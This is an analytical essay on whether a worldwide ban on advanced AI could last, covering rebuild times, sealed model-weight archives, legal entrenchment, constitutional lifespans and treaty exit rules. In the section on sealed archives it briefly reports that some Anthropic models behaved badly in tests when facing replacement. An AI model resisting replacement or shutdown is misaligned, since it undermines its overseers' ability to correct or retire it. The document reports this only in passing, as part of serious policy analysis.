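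Falling costs matter mainly because they increase the number of organisations that could break the ban. Suppose 20 governments and companies can afford a $1 billion training run, and each has a 0.01% chance a year of secretly completing one. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 0.2% a year, and the ban has an 82% chance of lasting a century. If the cost falls to $1 million and 20,000 organisations can afford it, each with the same 0.01% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 86% a year. Many of the newcomers might be less capable or less interested, but monitoring them all would take far more inspectors.

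This makes research on algorithms particularly important. A better algorithm makes every later attempt to rebuild AI cheaper, and its discoverer can email it to anyone, whereas demolishing a chip plant slows only one attempt.

### Sealed archives

Some copies of AI models will survive because developers have promised to keep them. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had released to the public for at least as long as the company existed. It made the same promise for future models that it used extensively inside the company.

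Anthropic gave several reasons. In tests, some of its models had behaved badly when they faced replacement, and a promise not to delete them might make such behavior less likely. Some users had become attached to particular models, and researchers wanted to study old ones. The company also thought models might have interests of their own that mattered morally, although it was very unsure.

These reasons make sense for a company that regularly replaces its models, but the promise would have a different effect if AI were being dismantled. Retired models are normally out of date, so archiving them adds little to what people can already do. If governments shut down every model on the same day, the archive would include the best models in the world. Anyone with enough chips who gained access to it could have advanced AI running again within days.

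Governments could delete the archives, but this would conflict with Anthropic's promise and destroy something valuable if models have interests. They could instead seal the archives by encrypting the weights and dividing the key among several custodians. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret so that a chosen number of holders can recover it together, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

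Suppose seven countries each hold a share and any five can open the archive. If each has a 10% chance of agreeing to a reckless reactivation, and they decide independently, the chance that at least five agree is about 1 in 5,700. If each also has an independent 10% chance of losing its share, the chance of losing the archive for good is about 2.6%. Requiring six countries instead of five would make reckless reactivation less likely but permanent loss more likely.

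The weak point is the assumption that the seven governments would decide independently. A war or a pandemic could persuade all of them at once that they needed advanced AI. This might be the emergency for which they had kept the archive, or the kind of panic that the ban's founders had feared. The custodians would also have to trust that nobody had made another copy before the archive was sealed.

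Archived weights are much less useful without chips to run them. If the chip factories are gone too, a government that recovers the key must still wait years for new hardware, and other governments would have time to object. Governments that wanted to keep their models but make reactivation slow could therefore preserve the weights and destroy the chips.

### Estimates for different levels of dismantlement

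Rebuilders can do several jobs at once, so the times for replacing each part don't simply add up. They can train a new model when the slowest of the other jobs is finished:

total time = longest of (chips, data centre, staff) + training

Suppose a government needs three and a half years to build a chip plant, another year to make enough chips, and six months to a year to train a model. Rebuilding would then take five to five and a half years. Building a data centre (two years) and assembling a team (one year) would not add to this, because both could be done while the chip plant was being built. Destroying data centres would therefore do little to delay a government that also lacked chip plants. A government that lacked only data centres could rebuild in two and a half to three years, and destroying its chip plants as well would roughly double that time.

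The times in the table below start when a well-funded government decides to rebuild, and they assume that every country has dismantled its AI. If only some have, the rest could carry on. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The table's estimates are for the first few years after dismantlement. Later, cheaper training could shorten the times and the loss of skilled people could lengthen them.

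| What has gone | What remains | Time to return to the 2026 frontier | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the models | Weights, chips, factories and staff | Hours or days | Rough estimate, no source |
| Closed models' weights | Open-weight models, chips, factories and staff | Days to return to a level three to seven months behind; perhaps a year to make up the rest | Raschka and Mantell and Stewart for the gap; no source for the rest |
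| All weights | Chips, factories and staff | Six to eighteen months | Rough estimate, no source |
| All weights, chips and data centres | Factories and staff | Two to three years | Epoch AI for building a data centre; no source for the rest |
| All weights and factories, and 99.9% of chips | Hidden chips and staff | A little over two years | Calculated from figures in Business Today and Epoch AI, assuming that one project has all the hidden chips |
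| All weights, chips, data centres and factories | Makers of chip equipment and staff | Five to six years | Rough estimate based on TSMC's Arizona plant |
| All of these, the makers of chip equipment and a generation of staff | Published methods and ordinary industry | Ten to twenty years | Rough estimate, no source |

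## Can a government bind its successors?

Even the most thorough dismantlement might delay the return of advanced AI by only ten to twenty years. After that, a ban would last only if later governments chose not to rebuild, so those who imposed it would want a way to bind those governments.

### Commitment devices

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he begs, they do. This commitment device works because Ulysses knows exactly what will tempt him, the temptation ends once the ship has sailed past, and the crew cannot hear the song. The founders of an AI ban could not predict every temptation or say when the danger would end, and the officials who enforced the ban would hear the same arguments for lifting it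 as everyone else.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how giving up options can strengthen one's position against an opponent. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has less hope of scaring it away. Similarly, lobbyists have less reason to press for a reversal if the government has demolished the factories and could not bring AI back for years.

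Even a sincere government may need a way to bind its later decisions. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott imagine a government that wants to keep houses off a flood plain and so says it will never build flood defences there. People realise that it will protect houses once they exist, so they build there anyway, and the government then builds the defences. It has learned nothing new and its values are the same, but the plan that was best at the start is no longer best. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

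An AI ban could fail in the same way. Suppose a government bans advanced AI and wants a company to convert its AI chip factory to make chips for cars. Converting the factory would earn the company $3 billion. Leaving it idle would earn $10 billion if the government later lifted the ban, and nothing if it didn't. The table shows the government's losses in each case, counting the danger from AI as a loss.

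| What the company does | What the government does | Government's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Converts the factory | Keeps the ban | Nothing |
| Leaves the factory idle | Keeps the ban | $10 billion, because it must guard the factory and somebody might still restart it in secret |
| Leaves the factory idle | Lifts the ban | $6 billion |

The government sincerely wants the company to convert. But if the factory is still there in five years, lifting the ban will save the government $4 billion. The company can work this out, so it leaves the factory idle and waits.

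Now suppose that lifting the ban would cost the government another $5 billion, perhaps because it would forfeit a deposit held by a third party. Lifting the ban would then cost $11 billion and keeping it only $10 billion. The company believes the promise and converts the factory, and the government never has to pay the penalty.

The penalty works only if it is larger than what the government would gain by breaking the ban. A war could make AI worth far more than $5 billion to the government. If the chance of such a crisis were 2% a year, the ban would have about a 2% chance of failing each year, even if its founders were sincere.

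Somebody also has to enforce the penalty. The philosopher Jon Elster helped to popularise the comparison between Ulysses and constitutions, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he doubted that societies bind themselves as individuals do. Ulysses had a crew to keep him tied to the mast, but a society has nobody outside it to enforce its constraints, so the people who impose them can usually remove them. Elster also thought that many constitution-makers were really trying to bind other people. He quoted the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who said that people in politics only ever try to bind others. An AI ban still in force after eighty years would bind other people, since almost everyone who had voted for it would be dead.

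### Why one legislature cannot bind the next

British and American lawyers have traditionally held that no legislature can bind its successors. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone reasoned that every parliament has the same absolute authority, so an earlier one cannot be superior to a later one. If two laws conflict, the later one takes precedence. In 1846, for example, the Ohio legislature "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat. It later moved the seat to Youngstown, and in 1879 the US Supreme Court ruled that it had the right to do so. The same rule would apply to the permanent ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar have proposed.

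Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue that the United States should abandon this rule and let legislatures entrench their laws, making them harder to change than ordinary ones. They imagine a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. A later legislature could repeal the two-thirds requirement by simple majority and then repeal the ban the same way, unless the drafters had made the requirement apply to its own repeal.

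Preventing evasion would be harder. The later legislature could leave the ban in place but rename the park a "recreational area", or fine any police officer who ticketed a cyclist. Posner and Vermeule reply that judges already have to spot such tricks when people try to get around tax laws or the Constitution. That is true, but AI would be a particularly hard case. A Congress that wanted superintelligence could define the term so narrowly that no real system qualified, or stop paying the inspectors.

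The two professors think entrenchment could be useful. Lenders might charge a government less interest if a later majority could not easily refuse to repay them. They also point out that legislatures constrain their successors all the time. A law with an expiry date lapses whether or not the current legislature wants it to, and inertia makes early decisions hard to undo. Parliament wrote Britain's unions with Scotland (1706) and Ireland (1800) into laws that were meant to be permanent. Later parliaments overrode parts of these laws, but only after they had lasted longer than many constitutions.

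Roberts and Chemerinsky defended the traditional rule in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003), and other scholars have argued that the original meaning of the US Constitution forbids entrenchment. A practical objection is that a party with a majority of one could pass its whole programme in its last week in office and require a two-thirds vote to repeal any of it. The comparison with expiry dates doesn't resolve this objection, because a simple majority can pass an expired law again but could not repeal an entrenched one.

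Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether courts should enforce entrenched laws. If courts did not enforce them, a majority could break an entrenched AI ban unless its own members chose to keep it.

Legislators can sometimes get much the same effect without formally entrenching a law. Levinson and Sachs (2015) call this functional entrenchment, and their examples include changing who can vote and handing decisions to courts, agencies or international bodies. Founders of an AI ban might give the inspectors their own source of income, so that a hostile legislature could not quietly cut their funding. They could also help AI engineers move into other well-paid work, which would leave fewer people with a reason to campaign against the ban.

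### Supermajorities and unamendable clauses

Legislators have to obey their country's constitution, so a ban written into it would be harder to repeal than an ordinary law. Most constitutions require more than a simple majority for an amendment, usually two-thirds of the legislature.

Requiring a two-thirds majority to lift a ban, rather than a simple majority, can make the ban much more likely to last. Suppose that on average 35% of legislators want to lift it, and that this share varies randomly, staying within 10 percentage points of the average in about two years out of three. A simple majority would want to lift the ban in about 7% of years, but a two-thirds majority would in only about 0.08%. If each year were independent of the last, the ban would have a 0.1% chance of lasting a century under a simple-majority rule and a 93% chance under a two-thirds rule.

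But if average support for lifting the ban rose to 60% of legislators, the chance of a two-thirds majority would rise to about 25% a year. Supermajority rules protect a ban much better against temporary shifts in opinion than against lasting ones.

The United States failed to make its ban on alcohol permanent. The Eighteenth Amendment took effect in 1920, and repealing it required the support of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, one of its main sponsors, said that repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. But the ban was already unpopular, and the Depression made the jobs and tax revenue from legal brewing much more attractive. In March 1933, without waiting for repeal, Congress legalised weak beer by deciding that drinks with up to 3.2% alcohol did not count as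 intoxicating. The states completed the repeal that December.

A majority can also reinterpret a supermajority rule. The US Senate's rules require a two-thirds vote to end debate on any change to the rules. FindLaw's *Can the Senate Bind Itself So That Only a Supermajority Can Change* reports that most constitutional analysts think each new Senate can set its own rules by simple majority anyway. Another rule required 60 votes to end debate on nominations. In 2013, 52 senators voted to reinterpret it, without changing its text, so that a simple majority was enough for most nominations.

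Some constitutions go further and forbid certain amendments. Germany's Basic Law, adopted in 1949, rules out any amendment that would affect the principles of human dignity and democracy or the country's division into federal states. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) describes a forerunner in Norway's 1814 constitution, which forbids amendments that would alter its "spirit".

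The German clause has lasted 77 years, but no government has seriously tried to abolish democracy or the states. The Basic Law may also allow a way around the clause, because its final article provides for the whole Basic Law to lapse if the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

Unamendable clauses have been less effective when a powerful person wanted to remove them. The Honduran constitution of 1982 limited presidents to one term and forbade amending that limit. In 2015 the country's Supreme Court ruled that the limit did not apply, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term two years later. Tunisia's 2014 constitution also had several unamendable clauses, including one protecting the limit on presidential terms. President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021 and replaced the constitution the following year.

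The US Constitution's guarantee that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent has been much more successful. No state has lost its equal vote since 1789. Small states gain a great deal from this clause and have the power to defend it. An AI ban would be more secure if it had similarly powerful defenders who would lose something obvious and immediate if it ended. People who had merely avoided a catastrophe because of the ban might not feel that they were losing anything.

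### How long constitutions last

A clause that nobody can amend still disappears if the whole constitution does, unless the next constitution includes it. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traced the constitutional history of every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. Of the 792 constitutions it identified, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended and 192 were still in force. It counted a constitution as dead if a government suspended it, or replaced it without following the constitution's own amendment rules.

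They then used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It can include patients who are still alive. Likewise, a constitution adopted in 1990 and still in force in 2006 counts as having lasted at least sixteen years.

Constitutions lasted 17 years on average. Half ended within 18 years, about 7% lasted less than two years, and only 19% reached 50. The average was 32 years in Western Europe, but only about 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. The overall average has fallen from 21 years before the First World War to 12 since.

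Other figures for how long constitutions last are in circulation, partly because the researchers kept improving their data. An early draft by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2006) gave a mean of 14.9 years and a median of 8. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, says half of constitutions last more than 19 years. The publisher's online description of the book says "nine years" instead, which is probably a misprint for nineteen.

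| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | Median lifespan | 2006 draft |
| 9 years | Probably a misprint for 19 | Publisher's website |
| 14.9 years | Mean lifespan | 2006 draft |
| 17 years | Mean lifespan | 2007 paper |
| 18 years | Age by which half have died, from survival analysis | 2007 paper |
| 19 years | Age that half outlive | 2009 book |

Two countries have an outsized effect on these averages, as a review of the book points out (*Book Review*, 2009). The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions and Haiti 24, together about 7% of the total.

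If half of constitutions end within 19 years, their risk of ending averages about 3.6% a year over that period. An AI ban with the same yearly risk would have less than a 3% chance of lasting a century. The risk falls as constitutions get older. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (Elkins, 2009) reports that it peaks at about 2.7% a year around age 15 and drops to 2% by age 50. These rates are too low to fit a median of 19 years, since at least 59% of constitutions would last that long if the risk never exceeded 2.7%. But even at 2% a year, a constitution that had reached age 50 would have only a 36% chance of reaching 100.

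Elkins and his co-authors think most constitutions end because a president or other leader finds them inconvenient. Brazil's constitution of 1934 barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and introduced another. Crises make this more likely, because they give leaders an excuse to take more power, or they bring in new leaders who feel no loyalty to the old rules. In the 2007 analysis, a coup roughly doubled the risk of a constitution ending in that year and the next two. Defeat in war raised the risk by about half, and new constitutions in neighbouring countries also raised it. Still, more than half of constitutions survived major shocks.

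Citizens and officials can sometimes stop a leader from breaking the rules, but each of them needs to know that others will join in. A well-known written rule helps, because everyone can see when the leader has broken it. This may be why more detailed constitutions lasted slightly longer, to the researchers' surprise. It is also a reason to write an AI ban in terms that ordinary people can understand. A ban on chip factories would be easier for the public to check than a 10^24 FLOP limit on training runs, because anyone could tell whether a factory had reopened.

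A rule can also outlive the constitution that contains it. Elkins and his co-authors compared 92 features of old and new constitutions and found a correlation of 0.53, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Many rules evidently carry over, so a popular AI ban might survive several changes of constitution.

### Why flexible constitutions last longer

Elkins and his co-authors found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are fairly easy to amend. Such a constitution had a 70% chance of reaching the age of 50, compared with 13% for one that was fairly hard to amend. These figures correspond to an average risk of ending of about 0.7% a year for the first and 4% for the second. Leaders who can change a rule that is in their way have less need to throw out the whole document.

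Some of this difference may be due to trust between politicians, which may also make countries more willing to allow easy amendments. The researchers tried to account for this by holding other conditions constant, but they could not measure everything. The US Constitution is very hard to amend, yet it is the oldest still in force. Judges have adapted it by reinterpreting it, and the study found that constitutions that allowed courts to review laws had about a 40% lower risk of death.

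Norway has the second-oldest constitution still in force. Ginsburg and Melton point out that only 14 of the more than 900 constitutions written since 1789 have reached the age of 100, and that only two of the 37 written by the end of 1814, the American and the Norwegian, survive. Norway had no obvious advantage at the start. It adopted its constitution as Swedish troops prepared to take over the country, and within months had to accept a union with Sweden that lasted until 1905.

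Norway's 1814 constitution probably survived because Norwegians kept changing it. One parliament proposes an amendment, and the next elected parliament can pass it with a two-thirds majority. By 2014 Norway had made 316 amendments, which turned a country ruled largely by its king into a parliamentary democracy and gave women the vote.

A constitution can last even when particular rules in it do not. Norway's original constitution banned Jews and Jesuits from the country. Parliament lifted the ban on Jews in 1851, after 37 years, and the ban on Jesuits in 1956, after 142, without replacing the constitution. Similarly, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia have used amendments to remove limits that would have stopped them from running again, which saved the constitutions from being replaced.

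The founders of an AI ban would therefore have to choose between the risk that the constitution is replaced and the risk that the ban is amended away. Suppose a replacement constitution has an even chance of keeping the ban. In a rigid constitution with a 4% chance of being replaced each year, the ban would have about a 2% chance of ending each year, even if nobody could ever amend it. In a flexible one with a 0.7% chance of being replaced, the ban's yearly chance of ending would be about 0.35%, plus the chance that legislators removed it by amendment. The flexible constitution would protect the ban better only if the chance of removal by amendment was below about 1.6% a year.

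### How ordinary laws last

Ordinary laws are much easier to repeal than constitutions, yet many last longer. The best evidence comes from a 2023 study by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who traced the history of more than 800 policies that American states put to close referendums since 1900.

Old laws may have lasted because they were popular, so studying only laws that passed would not show whether passing them made a lasting difference. Freitas-Groff compared policies that narrowly passed with policies that narrowly failed, all within 2.5 percentage points of the required vote. Whether a policy gets 49.9% or 50.1% is largely luck, so the two groups should have been similar in other ways. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

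Policies that narrowly passed were about 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later than those that narrowly failed, according to *Zach Freitas-Groff*, Stanford IRiSS's summary of his research. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that failed at first. The gap narrowed mostly in the first few decades. He found a similar pattern in smaller samples of laws passed by Congress and referendums in other countries.

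Losing campaigners do try again. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill and Lang (2023) used the same method to study local votes on buying land for conservation. Places where a proposal narrowly failed later held, on average, about 0.5 more referendums and passed about 0.28 more than places where one narrowly passed, so later victories made up for only part of the original defeat.

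If 80% of laws are still in force after a century, their average hazard rate is only about 0.2% a year. This shows that a law can last a long time without formal entrenchment. It doesn't show that an ordinary law is safer than a constitutional clause in the same country, because American states have been unusually stable, whereas the data on constitutions include many countries that suffered coups and invasions. Freitas-Groff also counted a policy as still in force if some version of it was.

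The main reason laws last seems to be that people stop paying attention. A law stays in force until somebody repeals it, so its supporters can win by doing nothing, while its opponents have to get voters and legislators interested again. Freitas-Groff found that interest in an issue tends to peak around the referendum and then fade. He did not find that people changed their minds about a policy once it was in force.

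*Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1999) offers another explanation, that people who benefit from a policy adapt to it and then value it more. For example, a farmer might buy extra land because of a subsidy and then be ruined if the subsidy ended. Freitas-Groff found little evidence that policies built their own support in this way, but an AI ban might. After thirty years without advanced AI, millions of people would have trained for jobs it could do, and they would have good reason to oppose its return.

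An AI ban would probably attract more attention than most of the laws in his study. He found that important policies lasted about as long as minor ones, but that policies likely to attract more interest after the vote did not last as long. Technology companies could make enormous profits if a ban ended, and generals might want AI weapons. As training a model became cheaper, more organisations would have a reason to reopen the question. A hazard rate of 0.2% a year is therefore probably too low for an AI ban.

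Opponents might also weaken the ban without repealing it. Freitas-Groff found some signs that policies are less persistent when politicians can bargain over the details. Proposals that failed in Congress, for instance, often passed later in a weaker form. An AI ban would have many such details. A legislature that would never vote to end the ban might still allow an exemption for medical research, then one for defence, and then raise the limit on training runs from 10^24 FLOP to 10^25.

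## Can a treaty bind states for good?

A government that expects its successors to weaken an AI ban can promise other countries to keep it. Elster objected that a society has nobody outside it to enforce its political commitment devices, but treaty partners are outsiders with a reason to object if the promise is broken. Austria, Mexico, Norway and Britain argued in a joint statement that a legally binding obligation makes nuclear disarmament "significantly more irreversible" (quoted in Hiroshima for Global Peace, *Hiroshima Report 2024*, 2024). Pilat (2024), in *Toward Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, sees no technical fix that would stop former nuclear powers from rearming, and thinks political and legal approaches could be the best way forward.

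A treaty can be easier to undo than an ordinary law. Ratifying a treaty in the United States requires two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents left two major arms control treaties, in 2002 and 2019, without a vote in Congress. Repealing a law requires a vote of both houses. Some countries make leaving a treaty harder. In 2017 a South African court ruled that the government could not quit the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the government took back its notice of withdrawal.

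### What the law of treaties allows

Most of the rules on treaties are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which governments adopted in 1969. The United States has never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they believe they are legally required to. States must carry out their treaties in good faith and cannot excuse a breach by citing their own laws. If a country's parliament legalised advanced AI while the country was still bound by a treaty banning it, the country would be in breach.

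A state can leave a treaty only in ways that the treaty or the Vienna Convention permits, usually by following the treaty's own exit clause. If all the members agree, they can also release one member or end the whole treaty. No treaty can therefore stop its members from ending an AI ban if they all stop fearing AI.

Many treaties are "of unlimited duration", which means only that they have no expiry date. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 both contained this phrase, along with a right to leave at six months' notice. The United States used that right to leave both treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) began with a 25-year term. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely but kept its exit clause.

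If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention forbids leaving unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state with such a right must give twelve months' notice. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, traces this vague rule to a disagreement among the lawyers who drafted it. One of them, Humphrey Waldock, proposed letting states leave alliances and most trade agreements but keeping peace, boundary and disarmament treaties in force indefinitely. His colleagues could not agree on these categories, so lawyers still have to argue about the nature of each treaty.

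An AI ban with no exit clause would certainly lead to arguments about whether states could leave it. Supporters of the ban could point out that nearly every major arms control treaty has an exit clause, so the drafters must have left it out deliberately. Opponents could reply that no government would give up its right to defend itself without saying so. The drafters could avoid the argument by expressly prohibiting withdrawal, but Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, knew of no international instrument that does this.

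A 1934 agreement between the United States and Cuba comes close to binding a state for good. It lets the United States keep its naval base at Guantánamo Bay until it leaves or both countries agree to change the terms. Cuba's government has wanted the Americans out for more than sixty years. The agreement has lasted because the stronger party benefits from it and has troops at the base, an arrangement most countries would not want to copy.

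Cheating by one member can also free the others from a treaty. After a serious breach, the other members can suspend or end the treaty if they all agree. Any one of them can suspend it for itself if the breach radically changes everybody's position. A serious breach of an AI ban would almost certainly meet this test, because one secret superintelligence could endanger every country that had kept its promise. The other members could then lawfully restart their own programmes. Drafters could write different rules into the treaty, for example by requiring members to act together against the cheat before any of them could suspend the ban.

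States sometimes argue that a treaty no longer binds them because circumstances have changed. The Vienna Convention accepts this argument only if nobody foresaw the change, the original circumstances were an essential reason for agreeing, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. The International Court of Justice rejected such arguments from Iceland in 1973 and Hungary in 1997. A government that wanted AI because of a war, or because chips had become cheap, would have a weak case, since anyone could have foreseen both. It would have a better case if researchers had proved that AI was safe, though the proof would not change its duty not to build AI. The founders could weaken even this case by stating in the treaty that they had considered such a discovery.

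A state that gives notice of withdrawal must still meet its treaty obligations until the notice period ends. If the chips and factories were still in place, a year's notice might double the time before a country had advanced AI again. If the factories were gone and took five years or more to rebuild, a year's notice would lengthen that time by a much smaller proportion.

### Easy exits, hard exits and none

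A state can leave the NPT at three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". Most other arms control treaties contain nearly the same words. A state leaving the NPT must give its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council, but it alone judges whether those reasons are good enough.

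North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. On 10 January 2003 it revived the notice and announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the required three months. Other members have never agreed on whether this was lawful. The Security Council did nothing to stop the withdrawal, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

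In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN committee that oversees the treaty concluded that the omission was deliberate, because a protocol negotiated at the same time does have an exit clause. The committee also reasoned that the rights belong to the people living in a country, so a change of government cannot take them away. The UN Secretary-General rejected the withdrawal too, saying that every other member would have to consent. According to Helfer, North Korea seems to have accepted this, and in 2000 it sent the committee a long-overdue report.

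These cases suggest that barring withdrawal can keep even a very uncooperative government in a treaty. But North Koreans did not gain much freedom of speech from their government's continued membership. Staying in placed little burden on the government because nobody could make it comply. If North Korea had been unable to leave the NPT, it might well have built the bomb anyway, in breach of the treaty.

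A 1989 protocol to the same covenant abolishes the death penalty. It has no exit clause either, and most legal scholars think its members cannot leave. About ninety states have joined, and none has left. Its hardest test was probably in the Philippines, where the lower house voted in 2017 to bring back executions. The bill stalled in the Senate, but it is hard to know how much the treaty contributed. In the late 1990s, three Caribbean states withdrew from human rights treaties that did have exit clauses, after international bodies made executions almost impossible for them.

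The protocol's members are mostly countries that had already stopped executions and did not expect to resume them. China, India, Japan and the United States have stayed out. An AI ban with no exit might similarly attract every country with no prospect of building advanced AI, but few of the countries that might build it.

The ban on mining in Antarctica offers a compromise. It is part of an environmental protocol that came into force in 1998, and it has no expiry date, although people often claim that it ends in 2048. Until 2048, lifting the ban requires the agreement of every state with a vote on Antarctic matters. After that, any of those states can call a conference to review it. A proposal to lift the ban would then need a majority of the members, including three-quarters of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991. It would take effect only after three-quarters of the current voting states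 had ratified it, including all of the original 26. Even then, mining would stay illegal until binding rules to control it were in force.

The drafters added a way out because the United States would not accept a ban without one. If a conference adopts a change that does not take effect within three years, any member can leave the protocol by giving two years' notice. A state that wanted to leave on its own would therefore have to win a vote and then wait at least five years, so it could hardly leave before 2053.

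The Antarctic mining ban is probably the best existing model for an AI ban that is meant to be very hard to lift. It prevents governments from leaving suddenly and forces them to persuade others first. But nobody has tested it, because mining under thick ice thousands of kilometres from any customer would lose money, whereas advanced AI would be worth a great deal of money from the first day.

### How often states leave

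Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, but only 191 of the 5,416 treaties he examined, or 3.5%, had lost a member. The share was higher among older treaties. About 14% of those concluded in the first five years after the Second World War had lost a member by 2004. If the risk was constant, each of these treaties had roughly a 0.26% chance a year of losing its first member. Some withdrawals were harmless, as when states left an old labour convention because they had joined its replacement.

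An AI ban would probably do worse than this average. Most treaties deal with matters such as shipping or postal services, and governments seldom have an urgent reason to leave them. These treaties can also lose a member without much harm, whereas a single departure might defeat an AI ban. Of the NPT's roughly 190 members, only North Korea has left in 56 years, and it became a nuclear power.

The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines came into force in 1999 and lost no members for 26 years, but then five gave notice of withdrawal within two months. Its members had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). All five border Russia, which never joined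 the treaty and has used mines heavily in Ukraine.

Poland was the last to leave the Mine Ban Treaty (also called the Ottawa Convention), on 20 February 2026, after which the treaty had 162 members. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes the withdrawals as the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania plans to spend hundreds of millions of euros on new munitions, according to *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (UNN, 2026).

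The treaty's members have together spent about 4,000 years in it, so five exits amount to a risk of about 0.125% per member per year. If 20 states joined an AI ban and each independently had this annual chance of leaving, there would be about an 8% chance that all 20 were still members after a century. But the five states were responding to the same war, so their exits were not independent, and members of an AI ban might also respond together to a rival's breakthrough.

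Ukraine could not lawfully leave the landmine ban treaty as its neighbours did. According to the Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, a state must give six months' notice and cannot leave during an armed conflict. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended. According to UN News (2025), the campaigners who monitor the ban dispute Ukraine's right to do this and have found signs that it has been laying new mines. The wartime rule kept Ukraine formally bound by the treaty but apparently did not stop it from using mines. The rule may also have given the other five states a reason to leave while they were still at peace.

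The dispute over Russia's banned missile ended the INF Treaty after 31 years. The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left that August. Russia also complained that American missile defence sites in Europe used launchers that could fire banned cruise missiles.

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without either country having withdrawn. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, according to Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). It came into force in 2011 for ten years, and in 2021 the two governments used the one extension it permitted, which added five years. Russia stopped sharing data and allowing inspections in 2023, though both sides said they were still keeping to the limits, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports.

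*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months ended, the United States had not accepted Russia's offer to keep the main limits, and the two countries were not negotiating, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but that is still a long way from a new cap on warheads.

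Inertia helps ordinary laws survive, but a treaty with an expiry date ends unless both sides agree to renew it. An AI ban of unlimited duration would avoid this problem.

### The irreversibility paradox

Governments want arms control agreements to last, because scrapping weapons achieves little if the other side can soon rebuild its own. They also want to be able to leave if the world becomes more dangerous. Rodgers and Williams (2023), in *The Irreversibility Paradox*, argue that negotiators have to satisfy both wishes, and that more flexible agreements last longer.

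Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, urged President Reagan to insist on an exit clause in the INF Treaty because he feared the United States might need the missiles to offset Soviet tanks. Helfer compares exit clauses to insurance. They encourage more states to join and to promise more than they otherwise would, but if leaving is too easy, members have less reason to rely on one another.

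The claim that flexible agreements last longer is harder to support. Rodgers and Williams examine six cases, which the table updates.

| Agreement | Flexibility | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (in force 1975) | Exit at three months' notice; no inspections | Still in force, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it from the start |
| INF Treaty (1988) | Exit at six months' notice | The United States left in 2019, after accusing Russia of cheating |
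| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (1991), parallel pledges to cut short-range weapons | Not legally binding | Both sides cut their arsenals, but the United States later judged that Russia was not keeping its pledges |
| New START (2011) | Exit at three months' notice; fixed term | Expired in 2026 |
| Plutonium disposal agreement (2011) | Either side could change its method if the other agreed | Russia suspended it in 2016, after the United States gave up the agreed method |
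| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Not a treaty; many limits had end dates | The United States left in 2018, and Iran then broke the limits |

All six agreements were flexible in some way, so they cannot show how a rigid one would have done. The two that were not legally binding did no better than the treaties. Only the Biological Weapons Convention still works reasonably well, and it may have lasted partly because it has no inspectors to catch violations.

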